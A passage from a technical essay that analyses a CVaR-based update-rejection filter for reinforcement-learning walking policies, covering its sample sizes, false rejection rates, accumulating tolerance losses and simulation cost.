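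As a simplified example, suppose each update is equally likely to raise or lower the CVaR by 10%. Under ordinary training, the CVaR would rise and fall at random. With δ = 0.05 and exact estimates, the filter would reject every update that lowered the CVaR and accept every update that raised it, so the CVaR would climb even though the updates had no overall tendency to raise it. But if every available update lowered the CVaR by 10%, the filter would reject them all and leave the policy unchanged.

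Rahn and colleagues looked for evidence of routes to steadier policies by mixing the weights of two existing ones:

θ(z) = z·θ₁ + (1 − z)·θ₂, with z between 0 and 1

The parameters equal θ₂ at z = 0, θ₁ at z = 1, and a weighted average of the two in between. There is no obvious reason why a policy with averaged parameters should be able to walk.

The first step was to choose pairs of TD3 policies with similar mean returns but different amounts of spread after an update. The line between two policies from separate training runs crossed wide regions of very low return. If the policies came from the same run, the return stayed high along the whole line while the landscape changed from rough to smooth. These same-run policies were at least 100,000 training steps apart, and one halfcheetah pair was 700,000 steps apart.

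In a larger experiment, Rahn and colleagues randomly sampled 500 pairs from the same run and 500 from different runs for each of the four walking tasks, and created 100 intermediate policies per pair. They estimated each intermediate policy's mean return after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0003 to its weights. They counted the policy as a collapse if this return was below 10% of the lower of the two endpoints' returns. Pairs from the same run had almost no collapses on average, far fewer than pairs from different runs. A smaller experiment with PPO on the four Atari games, using at least 20 pairs of each kind per game, also found far fewer collapses for pairs from the same run.

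The 10% threshold is lenient. If the endpoints return 3,000 and 2,800, an intermediate policy counts as a collapse only if its mean return falls below 280, so a policy that averages 500 doesn't count. Neither does one that returns 3,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, because its mean is 1,500. For the hand-picked same-run pairs, Rahn and colleagues also plotted the mean and standard deviation along the line, using 1,000 random disturbances per policy. The mean stayed roughly constant or changed smoothly, which is stronger evidence than the collapse count, but it covers only three pairs per task.

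Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours, within which mixing does no harm. Research on supervised learning offers another possible explanation for the valleys between runs. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight low-loss paths between two networks typically exist only if the networks shared the early part of training or if one network's units are rearranged to match the other's.

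The order of the hidden units matters when averaging two networks, even though swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the function a network computes. For example, a tiny network might have one unit that computes max(0, x) and another that computes max(0, −x), and output the first value minus the second, which is x. Averaging this network's weights with those of its swapped version sets every weight to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. For the same reason, two independently trained walkers could have nearly the same gait and still have a valley between them.

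A valley on the straight line also doesn't rule out a curved route around it. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) proves that the set of policies above any given level of expected return is connected, both for policies stored as a table and for a class of neural networks. The theorem covers expected return, not fragility, and doesn't show how an algorithm could find the route.

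The interpolation results don't show that the filter can find a path to a steadier policy. Interpolation follows a line to a known policy, while the filter can only accept or reject the updates that TD3 proposes, which may not point along that line. The CVaR could also dip on the way to a steadier policy even where the mean return doesn't, and the filter would then reject further updates along that path. The distances also differ greatly, since the filtering experiments lasted only 40 gradient steps, and a weight that moved by the full learning rate of 0.0003 at each step would change by 0.012. Rahn and colleagues therefore present the idea that filtering can find stabilising paths as a conjecture and test it by running the algorithm and measuring the LTP.

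### When to test, how often and with which minibatches

Rahn and colleagues start the filter from policies already trained with TD3, and suggest that tuning after training may be worthwhile before anyone uses a policy. Jabs and colleagues instead include the method among the algorithms they train for 60 million steps with PPO. Testing from the start of training can fail because an untrained policy may have a negative CVaR. If the CVaR is −100 and δ is 0.05, the candidate needs at least −95, so the test would reject even a candidate exactly as good as the current policy. It makes more sense to wait until the policy earns a clearly positive return.

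Starting from a saved policy also requires the rest of the training state, including the replay buffer to draw minibatches from and Adam's two moving averages to give the trial updates the right size. When both averages start at zero, Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by about the full learning rate, unless the gradient is tiny. In the middle of training, steps are usually smaller because gradients of opposite sign partly cancel in m, Adam's average of past gradients. With a fresh optimizer, the test would therefore measure a wider neighbourhood than training would explore.

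The published algorithm tests every proposed update. One suggestion is to test only every q steps, which divides the average amount of testing per update by q. After a failed test, the algorithm would then have to return to a snapshot saved at the last successful one, discarding all the updates since then, good and bad. Returning only one step would leave the earlier untested updates in place. A larger q also gives the policy more time to move into a region where most proposed updates are harmful.

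With TD3 or SAC, the test can vary the minibatches by drawing each one at random from the replay buffer, at the size used in training. Larger minibatches would give more accurate gradients, which would make the trial updates too similar. Adam already makes them fairly similar because all N trial updates to a policy share the same earlier average m, and the new gradient has a weight of only 0.1.

PPO has no replay buffer, so it needs a new batch of experience for each trial update. In the training setup of Rahn and colleagues, 2,048 parallel simulations ran for 16 steps between updates, giving 32,768 steps per batch. At that batch size, 1,000 trial updates would need about 33 million steps of new experience, not counting the steps needed to run the resulting policies. Drawing different minibatches from one shared batch requires far fewer simulation steps, but it leaves out the variation that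 comes from collecting different experience. Adding random noise to the weights, as in the interpolation experiments, requires no gradients, but it disturbs the policy equally in all directions. Real updates change the policy more in some directions than in others, so a policy could withstand the noise and still be fragile under updates from its own training algorithm.

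## Setting the sample size, tolerance and reference point

Running the test requires choosing N, the number of trial updates per estimate, and the tolerance δ. The literature gives little guidance on either. Rahn and colleagues report α = 0.1 but not the N or δ of their rejection experiments. When they surveyed 600 policies, they used 1,000 samples for each. Jabs and colleagues reran the test as a baseline but report none of the three values.

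The effects of each choice are easy to calculate for the invented policy A, which returns 3,000 after 95% of updates and 500 after the rest. The examples below use α = 0.1 unless they state another value.

### Failures that never enter the sample

Suppose the current policy returns 3,000 after every update, while the candidate returns 3,000 after 99% of updates and 500 after 1%. The candidate's true CVaR is 2,750, about 8% below the current policy's, so the test should reject the candidate at δ = 0.05.

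With N = 100, the chance that none of the candidate's trial updates fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Both estimates are then 3,000, so the candidate passes. A single failure would lower its estimate to 2,750, below the threshold of 2,850. With N = 1,000, the candidate passes only if six or fewer trial updates fail. About ten failures are expected, so this happens roughly 13% of the time.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, 1,000 samples have the same 37% chance of containing no failures. Missing them hardly affects the decision at α = 0.1, because such failures lower the CVaR by only 25 points and a perfect estimate would pass the candidate too. At α = 0.01, they lower it by 250 points. It is reasonable to worry about failures this rare in a run with half a million updates, and anyone who does needs a smaller α as well as a larger N. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 3/p samples,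 where p is the failure rate, so a rate of 1% takes 300 samples and a rate of 0.1% takes 3,000.

### How often the test rejects an identical copy

The opposite error is to reject a harmless update. To see how often this happens, suppose the current policy is A and the candidate is an exact copy of it. A test without sampling error would always accept the copy.

With N = 100, the estimate is the average of the ten lowest returns. If K of the 100 trial updates fail, and K is at most 10, the estimate is

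3,000 − 250·K

K has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.18. The estimate therefore has a standard deviation of about 250 × 2.18 ≈ 545 around a true value of 1,750. (It is really about 533, because the estimate can't go below 500.)

Write K′ for the number of failures in the copy's sample. The test rejects the copy if

3,000 − 250·K′ < 0.95 × (3,000 − 250·K)

which simplifies to K′ > 0.95·K + 0.6. For every K from 0 to 9, this means that the test rejects the copy if its sample contains even one more failure than the current policy's. The two samples tie about 13% of the time, counting ten or more failures as ten. The copy has more failures in half of the remaining cases, so the test rejects it about 43% of the time. The tolerance does almost nothing here: it allows a drop of 87.5 points, while one extra failure costs 250.

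With N = 1,000, the estimate averages the lowest 100 returns, and each failure lowers it by 25 points. The standard deviation is 6.89 for K and therefore 25 × 6.89 ≈ 172 for the estimate. The test rejects the copy if K′ exceeds 0.95·K + 6. The difference K′ − 0.95·K has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 6.89 × √(1 + 0.95²) ≈ 9.5, so it exceeds 6, and the test rejects the copy, about 36% of the time. Using ten times as many rollouts has reduced the false rejection rate by only seven percentage points.

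The same calculation for other settings gives these false rejection rates:

| Samples per estimate | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 42% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 22% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Getting the rate down to 5% at δ = 0.05 would take about 20,000 samples per estimate.

Policy A is a hard case because its CVaR depends entirely on a count of rare events. If a policy's returns followed a bell curve with A's mean and standard deviation, 1,000 samples would give a false rejection rate of only about 2% at δ = 0.05. But the method is meant to repair policies that occasionally collapse, and the estimate is least reliable for those policies.

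A high rejection rate can therefore be largely noise. If the test rejects a third of all updates to a policy like A, that isn't evidence that any of them did harm. The rejection rates Rahn and colleagues measured are hard to interpret without knowing N and δ.

Noise also makes the test worse at separating better candidates from worse ones, which filtering depends on. For A, a candidate with a 10% higher CVaR has a failure rate of 4.3%, and one with a 10% lower CVaR has a failure rate of 5.7%. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the test accepts the better candidate about 87% of the time and the worse one about 36% of the time. With N = 100, it accepts them about 66% and 48% of the time, which is not much better than accepting at random.

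The false rejection rate is easy to measure before training starts. One can collect, say, 10,000 post-update returns for the starting policy, repeatedly draw two random sets of N from them, and count how often the test rejects one set against the other. If the rate is 40%, N is too small or δ is too strict for that policy.

It might also help to use the same N minibatches for both policies instead of drawing them separately, as the published algorithm does. With shared minibatches, a deterministic simulator and the same optimizer state, an identical copy of the current policy would produce the same returns and always pass (if its CVaR is positive). For a real candidate, the benefit depends on whether a minibatch that breaks the current policy tends to break the candidate too. Nobody seems to have measured this.

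### What a guarantee would cost

These figures rely on knowing A's distribution. A concentration bound limits the estimation error without such knowledge. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, restate one that Thomas and Learned-Miller proved in 2019. They write it for costs, where high values are bad, so for returns the signs change. If all returns lie between a and b, the bound implies that the estimate exceeds the true CVaR by more than ε with probability at most η, as long as

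N ≥ (b − a)² · ln(1/η) / (2·α²·ε²)

For returns between 500 and 3,000, take ε = 87.5, which is 5% of A's CVaR, and η = 0.05:

N ≥ 2,500² × 3.00 / (2 × 0.1² × 87.5²) ≈ 122,000

That is the number of rollouts for one estimate of one policy. For A itself, a normal approximation gives about 10,500. The bound requires nearly twelve times as many because it has to hold for every distribution in the range.

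Because α² is in the denominator, the required number of samples grows quickly as α shrinks. At α = 0.01, the same accuracy would require a hundred times as many samples, or about 12 million. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) points out that the error of an older bound by Brown scales with 1/√α instead of 1/α, so the same change in α would multiply N only by ten. But Brown's bound requires a continuous distribution, and A's is not continuous. It also requires more samples at α = 0.1, about 167,000.

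Both bounds need a limit on how bad a return can get. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) drops this requirement and assumes only that extreme values become rare fast enough. But its bound contains constants that depend on the density of returns near the α-quantile, so we can't use it to calculate N in advance. A finite range is a reasonable assumption for episodes of at most 1,000 steps with a limited reward per step.

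I don't think anyone should choose N from the worst-case formula. It is useful mainly as a warning that, with a thousand samples, the test is a heuristic filter with no meaningful guarantee about any single decision.

### How small losses add up

Even perfect estimates would leave a problem with the tolerance. The test compares each candidate with the latest accepted policy, so every accepted step can lower the CVaR by a share δ of what is left. After k such steps, the remaining share can be as low as

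(1 − δ)ᵏ

At δ = 0.05 this first drops below one half after 14 steps, when it is 0.49. Fourteen accepted steps can therefore halve the CVaR, taking A from 1,750 to about 853, even though each step passed the test. Over 40 accepted steps the CVaR could fall to 13% of its starting value. To rule out a halving over 40 steps, δ would have to be at most about 0.017, far below the noise in the table above. Over hundreds of thousands of updates, no practical δ gives any protection.

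This is a worst case, and a run is unlikely to lose the full permitted amount at every step, since some accepted updates will raise the CVaR. But TD3 updates the policy to raise the predicted return, and a faster gait may also be more fragile, so the CVaR could plausibly decline slowly even while the mean return improves.

In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) analyse the same problem in a different setting, where a language model repeatedly edits a prompt and a rule decides which edits to keep. The prompt has to serve several categories of task, each with a score between 0 and 1. Their rule requires the average score to rise and allows each category's score to fall at most a fixed amount below a reference, which they call the anchor. They compare three anchors: the current prompt, the starting prompt, and the best level that each category has reached so far.

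With the current prompt as the anchor, they construct a chain of edits that each raise the average slightly and lower one category by exactly the tolerance. The rule accepts every edit, so after k edits the category has lost k times the tolerance. With the starting prompt as the anchor, no category can fall more than the tolerance plus twice the estimation error below its starting level, however many edits the rule accepts. With the best level as the anchor, the same limit applies to losses from that level.

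The proof doesn't depend on language models, so it carries over to CVaR. Write C₀ for the starting policy's true CVaR and Cₖ for that of a later accepted policy, and suppose every estimate in the run is within ε of the truth. The starting policy's estimate is at least C₀ − ε. To pass, the later policy's estimate must be at least (1 − δ) times that. Its true CVaR can be lower than its estimate by at most another ε, which gives

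Cₖ ≥ (1 − δ)·C₀ − (2 − δ)·ε

If the starting policy is A, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 87.5, no accepted policy can have a CVaR below about 1,492, however many steps the run takes. Hamm and Zhang's formulas for ε don't apply to CVaR because they are for averages of right and wrong answers. For CVaR, ε has to come from a bound like the one above and has to hold for every estimate in the run at once.

Their experiments are weaker evidence for walking robots, but they show that losses can accumulate in practice. The simulated loops made 300 decisions each, and edits that helped one category often hurt another. With the current state as the anchor, at least one category fell more than 0.2 below its starting value in 20–58% of runs. With either of the other anchors, this happened in under 1% of runs. In an experiment with a real language model, no category fell that far in any of 15 runs, even with the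 current prompt as the anchor, but those runs accepted only about four edits each, too few for losses to accumulate.

Both fixed reference points also let through fewer useful edits. In the language-model experiment, the average score rose by 0.37 with the starting prompt as the reference point and by 0.34 with the best level, compared with 0.44 under a rule that kept any edit with a better average.

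For post-update CVaR rejection, the starting policy is the easier reference to use. One can estimate its CVaR once, with 10,000 or more rollouts, and keep that figure for the whole run. But this reference doesn't protect later gains. If training starts from A and reaches B, whose CVaR is 2,685, a reference based on A would let the policy fall back to 1,662.5. Using the highest CVaR estimate so far would prevent this, but the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. With N = 1,000, the highest of twenty independent estimates of A's CVaR would be about 320 points above the truth on average. A policy exactly as good as A would then have only about a 10% chance of passing at δ = 0.05.

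A sensible but untested compromise is to keep the comparison with the current policy and add a floor based on the starting policy. After a large improvement, one can measure the new policy carefully and raise the floor by hand.

### When CVaR is negative

If the CVaR is negative, as it may be for an untrained policy, the factor (1 − δ) makes the test stricter instead of more lenient. This can also happen with a policy that usually does well. Suppose a policy returns 1,000 after 88% of updates and −200 after the other 12%. Its mean post-update return is 856, but the worst tenth of its returns are all −200, so its CVaR is −200. A candidate then needs a CVaR of at least −190 at δ = 0.05, and a larger δ raises the threshold further, to −160 at δ = 0.2. Such a case is plausible, since the 2023 data include negative returns.

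One fix is to subtract a share of the absolute value, making the threshold CVaR − δ·|CVaR|. For the policy above, this gives −210, as intended. But the tolerance becomes very small when the CVaR is close to zero. At a CVaR of 10, for example, it would be half a point.

An additive tolerance d, in units of return, avoids both problems:

CVaR_α(Y_θ′) ≥ CVaR_α(Y_θ) − d

One could set d to 5% of a good policy's return on the task, for instance 150 points if good policies earn about 3,000. One could also base d on the noise estimate. If the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 240 points when the policies are equally good, as it does for A at N = 1,000, then d has to be about 400 to keep false rejections near 5%.

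The additive form also makes the decision independent of an arbitrary choice in the reward. In halfcheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, adding one point of reward per step would raise every return by 1,000 without making any policy better or worse. This would loosen the multiplicative test by 50 points at δ = 0.05 but leave the additive test's decision unchanged.

Losses also accumulate under an additive tolerance. With d = 87.5, ten accepted steps can lower A's CVaR from 1,750 to 875, so a floor based on the starting policy is still necessary.

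### Fresh or stored estimates of the current policy

The published algorithm re-estimates the current policy's CVaR in every iteration, even after a rejection has left the policy unchanged. One could instead store the estimate and replace it only when a candidate is accepted, using the estimate already computed from that candidate's N returns. This would avoid nearly half of the rollouts, but it would change the kind of error the test makes.

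A candidate is more likely to pass if its estimate happens to be too high. With N = 1,000, an identical copy of A that passes against a fresh estimate has an estimate about 70 points too high on average. If the algorithm stores that estimate, it compares every later candidate with it. The error can be much larger in an individual case. If the stored estimate is two standard deviations too high, at about 2,095, the threshold is 1,990 and an equally good candidate passes only about 8% of the time, compared with about 69% if the estimate of the current policy were exact.

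In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) describe this effect, which they call lock-in, in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. When a loop reused the same 16 questions, the score of the instruction kept after 11 to 20 rounds overstated its real improvement over the starting instruction by about 13.6 percentage points. With 256 questions, the overstatement was 1.7 points. Later changes overstated their gains less than a model without lock-in predicted. This would be expected if an inflated score was holding candidates back, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

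Fresh estimates keep one lucky estimate from blocking progress for long, but they give harmful candidates more chances to be accepted. Hu and Tang prove that if every proposed change is equally harmful, a loop that draws new test questions each time will still accept some changes by luck, and will get steadily worse while measuring a gain at every accepted step. The CVaR test has the same weakness, since at N = 1,000 it accepts about a third of the updates that lower A's CVaR by 10%.

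Hu and Tang's results also give a reason not to expect too much from either choice. They tried drawing new questions every round in only one setting, with three runs, and it didn't raise the final gain. Several stricter acceptance rules improved isolated decisions but didn't reliably improve whole runs. Any refinement of the CVaR test would therefore be worth checking over a full run before use.

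A middle course is to pool estimates of the current policy across passes. If a rejection restores the full training state, the current policy's post-update distribution is the same in the next pass, so new returns can be added to the earlier ones. The algorithm would leave out the returns that got the policy accepted, since those are biased upwards. After several rejections, the estimate of the current policy becomes quite accurate. For A at N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, pooling lowers the false rejection rate from 36% to about 31%. The remaining false rejections come from noise in the candidate's estimate, which only more rollouts of the candidate can reduce.

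### Diagnosing a badly set test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test often rejects an identical copy of the current policy | N is too small, or the tolerance is smaller than the noise | Use more rollouts or a larger tolerance; try the same minibatches for both policies |
| It rejects copies almost always, even with a very large N | The CVaR is negative | Use an additive tolerance |
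| It accepts copies but rejects most real candidates | Most proposed updates do lower the CVaR | Change the training settings, such as the learning rate, before loosening the test |
| A long series of rejections follows one unusually high estimate | A stored estimate is too high | Estimate the current policy again with new minibatches |
| Candidates keep passing, but the CVaR declines over the run | Tolerated losses and false acceptances are adding up | Add a floor based on a careful estimate of the starting policy |
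| The samples contain no failures, but the policy collapses later in training | Failures are too rare for N and α | Use at least 3/p rollouts for a failure rate p, and a smaller α |

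## Counting the cost in rejected updates and simulation

Each rejection leaves the policy unchanged, so the rejection rate determines how many proposals a run needs. Rahn and colleagues show this rate for ant, walker2d, hopper and halfcheetah in a bar chart, but don't give the percentages. Each bar is a mean over starting policies and repeated runs, with its standard error. The axis is labeled up to 80%, and axes usually end near the tallest bar, so the test probably rejected most proposals on at least one task. Some of these rejections may come from noise in the CVaR estimates.

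If every proposal has the same chance r of rejection, one accepted update takes this many proposals on average:

1 / (1 − r)

On average, each accepted update takes two proposals at a rejection rate of 50%, five at 80% and twenty at 95%. The number also varies a good deal from one accepted update to the next. At 80%, about one in nine takes more than ten proposals.

Putting an average rejection rate into this formula can underestimate the number of proposals needed per accepted update. Suppose the test rejects 60% of proposals for half of the starting policies and 95% for the other half. The average rejection rate is 77.5%, for which the formula gives 4.4. But the first half need 2.5 proposals and the second half need 20, so the actual average is 11.25.

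The rejection rate also affects how to read the main experiment, which compared forty gradient steps with and without the filter. Rahn and colleagues don't say whether the forty include rejected proposals. At a rejection rate of 80%, forty proposals would change the policy only about eight times, while forty accepted updates would take about 200 proposals.

### Two thousand episodes for one decision

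One decision takes 2N trial updates and 2N rollouts, half for the current policy and half for the candidate, on top of the proposal itself. If an episode lasts at most T steps, the simulation per accepted update is up to

2·N·T / (1 − r)

environment steps. Rahn and colleagues used N = 1,000 and T = 1,000 when they surveyed their 600 policies. With these values, one set of returns takes up to a million environment steps, as many as the entire TD3 run that produced the policy, and each decision needs two sets. This is only an illustration, since the N of the rejection experiments is unknown.

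| Samples per estimate (N) | Steps per decision | Steps per accepted update, r = 50% | Steps per accepted update, r = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 20 million | 40 million | 100 million |

At N = 1,000, forty decisions take up to 80 million steps, as many as eighty TD3 training runs use. Testing all of the roughly half a million policy updates in one training run would take about a trillion steps.

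These counts also apply only to a deterministic simulator, where one rollout per policy is enough. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, mapped the returns around trained policies on 27 standard tasks, and ran each policy on their maps for at least 200,000 steps to keep the standard error small. At 200,000 steps each, the 2,000 policies evaluated for one decision would need 400 million steps. The CVaR test could use fewer steps, but it would need more than one rollout per policy.

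### What the algorithm throws away

The rejected proposal is a small part of the wasted gradient computation, because the algorithm also discards all 2N trial updates, even when the candidate passes. At N = 1,000, making 250 decisions takes as many policy gradients as a complete TD3 run. Each gradient takes fairly little compute, though, because it needs only one pass over 256 stored entries, whereas a rollout calls both the policy and the simulator up to a thousand times in a row.

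A rejection also discards experience, because Rahn and colleagues restore the replay buffer along with the networks. In their setup, TD3 takes two environment steps per policy update, so at a rejection rate of 80% it would take ten steps for every two it keeps. This loss is negligible compared with the millions of test steps, but it would matter where experience is hard to collect.

The discarded steps are valid records of how the environment behaves, and TD3 can learn from them regardless of which policy produced them. Restoring only the networks and keeping these steps would avoid wasting them, but later trial updates would draw on a slightly different buffer and so would no longer sample exactly the same distribution as before.

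The test episodes contain much more experience, including many falls, but the published procedure uses only their returns. Adding all of it to the replay buffer could push out everything TD3 had collected during training, because one decision can produce two million steps, twice the buffer's capacity.

### What can run in parallel

The evaluation rollouts require the most computation, but they are also the easiest part to run in parallel. All N trial updates to a policy start from the same weights, so they can run at the same time. The algorithm can compute the candidate before it tests the current policy, which allows all 2N episodes to run in one batch. In *Assessing Quality-Diversity Neuro-Evolution Algorithms Performance in Hard Exploration Problems* (2022), running 1,000 Brax rollouts at once on a single Tesla T4 GPU took almost the same time as running one.

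Steps within an episode have to run in order, since each state depends on the one before, but separate episodes can run in parallel. A batch of 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each therefore takes 1,000 consecutive simulation steps. TD3 training involves the same total number of environment steps, a million, but it runs them one at a time, alternating with updates, so it takes far longer. A GPU is also a poor choice for simulating one robot at a time. In the speed tests of *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) on a simulated humanoid, an ordinary processor was faster than the GPU when there was only one environment.

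For a rough idea of the waiting time, Lim, Grillotti and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Quality-Diversity through Massive Parallelism*, evaluated about 11,000 ant policies per second in Brax, in parallel batches of 8,192 on an RTX 2080, a consumer graphics card. Their episodes lasted only 100 steps, so a batch of 1,000-step episodes would take about seven seconds. The 2,000 episodes needed for one decision would easily fit in one batch, so forty decisions would take about five minutes, and half a million would take six weeks. The real times would probably be longer, because their policies had only 64 units per hidden layer instead of 256, and the estimate leaves out the trial updates.

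Accepted updates also have to run in sequence, because each proposal starts from the policy that the last accepted update produced. After a rejection, though, the algorithm restores the old state and the next proposal starts from the same policy. The algorithm could therefore test five candidates at once and accept the first to pass in an order fixed beforehand. At a rejection rate of 80%, at least one of the five would pass about 67% of the time. Picking the candidate with the highest estimated CVaR would be riskier, because it favours candidates whose CVaR was overestimated by chance.

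### Is direct estimation intractable?

Jabs and colleagues argue that estimating the post-update distribution directly "quickly becomes intractable in high-dimensional or long-horizon tasks". However, the number of steps required grows only in proportion to episode length.

Dimension affects the cost less directly. The number of returns needed for a given accuracy depends on α and the distribution of returns, not directly on the number of weights. But larger networks take longer to run and use more memory. A walker2d policy of the size Rahn and colleagues used has about 70,000 weights, so 2,000 copies take up roughly 0.6 gigabytes. With 100 million weights per policy, the copies would need 800 gigabytes, and the algorithm would have to test them in smaller groups.

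"Intractable" therefore seems too strong for the four walking tasks. Jabs and colleagues ran the rejection method on all four, in training runs of 60 million steps. They report neither the rejection rate nor the run time, so their experiments don't show how much computation the method required. The objection is much stronger for a slow simulator. At 1,000 steps per second, a single decision with N = 1,000 would take more than half an hour.

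### Why the test doesn't suit physical robots

Estimating risk on a physical robot takes time and can damage the robot, because the algorithm has to run a policy to estimate how bad the worst tenth of its outcomes is.

Suppose a walking robot sends commands to its motors 50 times per second, so a 1,000-step episode lasts 20 seconds. The 2,000 episodes needed for one decision would take 11 hours of continuous walking. If 5% of the updated policies failed, as with policy A, the robot would fall about 100 times. Forty decisions would involve about 4,000 falls and take more than 18 days, not counting the time needed to stand the robot up and repair it.

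A smaller N would reduce the number of falls, but the estimate would be less informative about the failures it is supposed to measure. Returns from a physical robot would also be harder to compare, because the robot can't start each episode in exactly the same position and its joints wear during the test. A fall can also damage the robot, and restoring the networks after a rejection doesn't repair that damage.

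A more practical approach is to do all the filtering in a simulator and put only the final policy on the robot. The CVaR then describes the simulated robot, and the real one may fail in other ways. Rahn and colleagues suggest that noisy neighbourhoods could contribute to failures when a policy moves from simulation to hardware, but they didn't test this on a robot.

### Cheaper versions of the test

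The simplest way to reduce simulation is to test only near deployment, once ordinary training is over. With N = 1,000, forty decisions at the end need less than a ten-thousandth of the simulation required to test throughout training. Late testing can't prevent a collapse during training, but keeping an earlier policy offers some protection.

Testing only every q updates also helps, though less than it might seem, because a failed test discards the whole block. As a pessimistic example, suppose a block passes only if each of its updates would have passed alone. The average number of updates kept per test is then

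q · (1 − r)^q

At r = 10%, testing every ten updates keeps about 3.5 updates per test, compared with 0.9 when testing every update. This cuts the simulation per kept update by almost three quarters. But at r = 50%, blocks of two keep no more updates per test than single updates do, and blocks of ten almost never pass. Longer blocks do better if later updates can repair earlier damage, or if most rejections come from noise, since each block is tested only once, whatever its length.

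Storing the estimate of the current policy saves almost half of the rollouts, but the algorithm may keep an estimate that is too high. A milder version reuses the estimate only among candidates that the algorithm tests together. Five candidates then need 6N rollouts instead of 10N.

The algorithm can also reject some candidates early without changing the decision. At N = 1,000, the estimate is the average of the lowest 100 returns. Once the algorithm has run 100 of the candidate's rollouts, the average of the lowest 100 so far can only stay the same or fall as more returns arrive, so it can reject the candidate as soon as this average drops below the threshold. If the current policy is B and the candidate is A, the threshold is about 2,551, and the average falls below it at the 18th failure, which takes about 360 rollouts on average instead of 1,000. Accepting a candidate still takes all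 1,000 rollouts. Stopping early saves little time on a GPU that runs 1,000 episodes in about the same time as one, but it could save a lot on a slower simulator.

Shortening the episodes would be a riskier way to reduce simulation. Failing policies often earn reward normally for hundreds of steps before they fail, so 100-step test episodes would miss many important failures.

Adding random Gaussian noise to the weights, as in the interpolation experiments, could replace the trial updates. This saves little for TD3, since it removes the gradient computations but none of the rollouts. PPO needs a new batch of experience for each trial update, so the change could save about as much simulation as the test rollouts use, or more.

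Noise may miss the directions in which a policy is fragile. Sullivan and colleagues plotted returns with the estimated policy gradient along one axis and a random direction along the other. Returns often changed much faster along the gradient, and on the hopper they dropped sharply in that direction.

The comparison isn't exact, because Sullivan and colleagues estimated each gradient from a million steps of experience. An update from one minibatch is much less accurate, so it points partly in a random direction. The interpolation experiments also used noise with a standard deviation of 0.0003, which equals TD3's full learning rate. Updates in the middle of training usually move the weights less, so noise of that size could also make a policy look more fragile than it is. Before relying on noise, it would be sensible to compare the starting policy's CVaR under 1,000 real updates with its CVaR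 under 1,000 random disturbances.

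## What the experiments show about robustness and mean return

Rahn and colleagues tested the filter on policies that TD3 had already trained. They took at least ten policies per walking task from noisy neighbourhoods and trained each for forty more gradient steps, with the rejection test in one set of runs and without it in the other. Each starting policy had five independent runs, so each set contains at least 200 runs. They measured the change in left-tail probability (LTP).

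The runs with the test reduced the LTP more by all three averages in the paper: the median, the mean and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. Each average has a 95% bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the results many times. Rahn and colleagues call the filter "strictly superior" to ordinary TD3 at reducing the LTP. The chart of this result has no printed values, so only the rough size of the difference is known.

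### Reading the log scale

The chart shows the improvement in the logarithm of the LTP:

improvement = log(LTP before) − log(LTP after) = log(LTP before / LTP after)

A fall in the LTP from 8% to 4% counts the same as a fall from 0.4% to 0.2%, since both halve it. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. In base 10, halving the LTP scores 0.30 and a tenfold reduction scores 1; with natural logarithms, the scores are 0.69 and 2.30. The axis for the interquartile mean has labels up to 0.8, and a value of 1 would probably have had its own label. The typical reduction with the test was therefore probably less than tenfold if the logarithms are base 10, and less than threefold if they are natural.

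A log scale suits a quantity that ranges from 0.1% to 10%, because otherwise the few most fragile policies would dominate the average. But it gives a nearly safe policy as much weight as a dangerous one. Suppose one policy improves from 1% to 0.1% while another worsens from 5% to 10%. The mean log improvement is +0.35 in base 10, but the average LTP rises from 3% to about 5%. The published averages don't rule out this pattern.

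The score is also undefined when a policy ends with no failures in its sample, because zero has no logarithm. If the policy started at 1%, replacing the zero with 0.1% gives a score of 1, and replacing it with 0.01% gives a score of 2. The paper doesn't explain how it treats such runs. The choice affects the mean most and the median least, so it helps that the test came out ahead on both.

### What happened to mean return

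Rahn and colleagues also plot the individual policies, with LTP on the horizontal axis and mean post-update return on the vertical axis. An arrow leads from each starting policy to the policy after the forty steps. The paper doesn't report the average change in mean return for any of the four tasks, or how many policies lost return or became more fragile. Its introduction says only that the improved parameters achieve "comparable return". Readers can't reliably work out these figures from the plots, because the vertical axes are labeled from 2,000 to 6,000 on ant and halfcheetah and from 0 to 3,000 on walker2d, and an arrow that drops by 100 points looks almost level.

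Some loss of mean return would not be surprising, because the test compares CVaR rather than the mean. In the invented example, moving from policy A to policy B cuts the LTP tenfold and lowers the mean post-update return by only 3%.

The test would also accept a much worse trade. Suppose a candidate returns only 1,900 after 99.5% of updates and 500 after the rest. Its 10% CVaR is 1,830, slightly above A's 1,750, so it passes. It has the same LTP as B and so gets the same score for improvement, but its mean post-update return is about a third lower than A's. A single small update is unlikely to cause a change that large, but a series of accepted updates could. The LTP result therefore needs to be reported with the mean return.

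### Why fragile policies may improve anyway

Ordinary TD3 seems to have lowered the LTP too. The labels on the chart's three axes start between 0.2 and 0.4, and the axes would have a label at zero if they reached it, so the average improvement without the test was probably positive.

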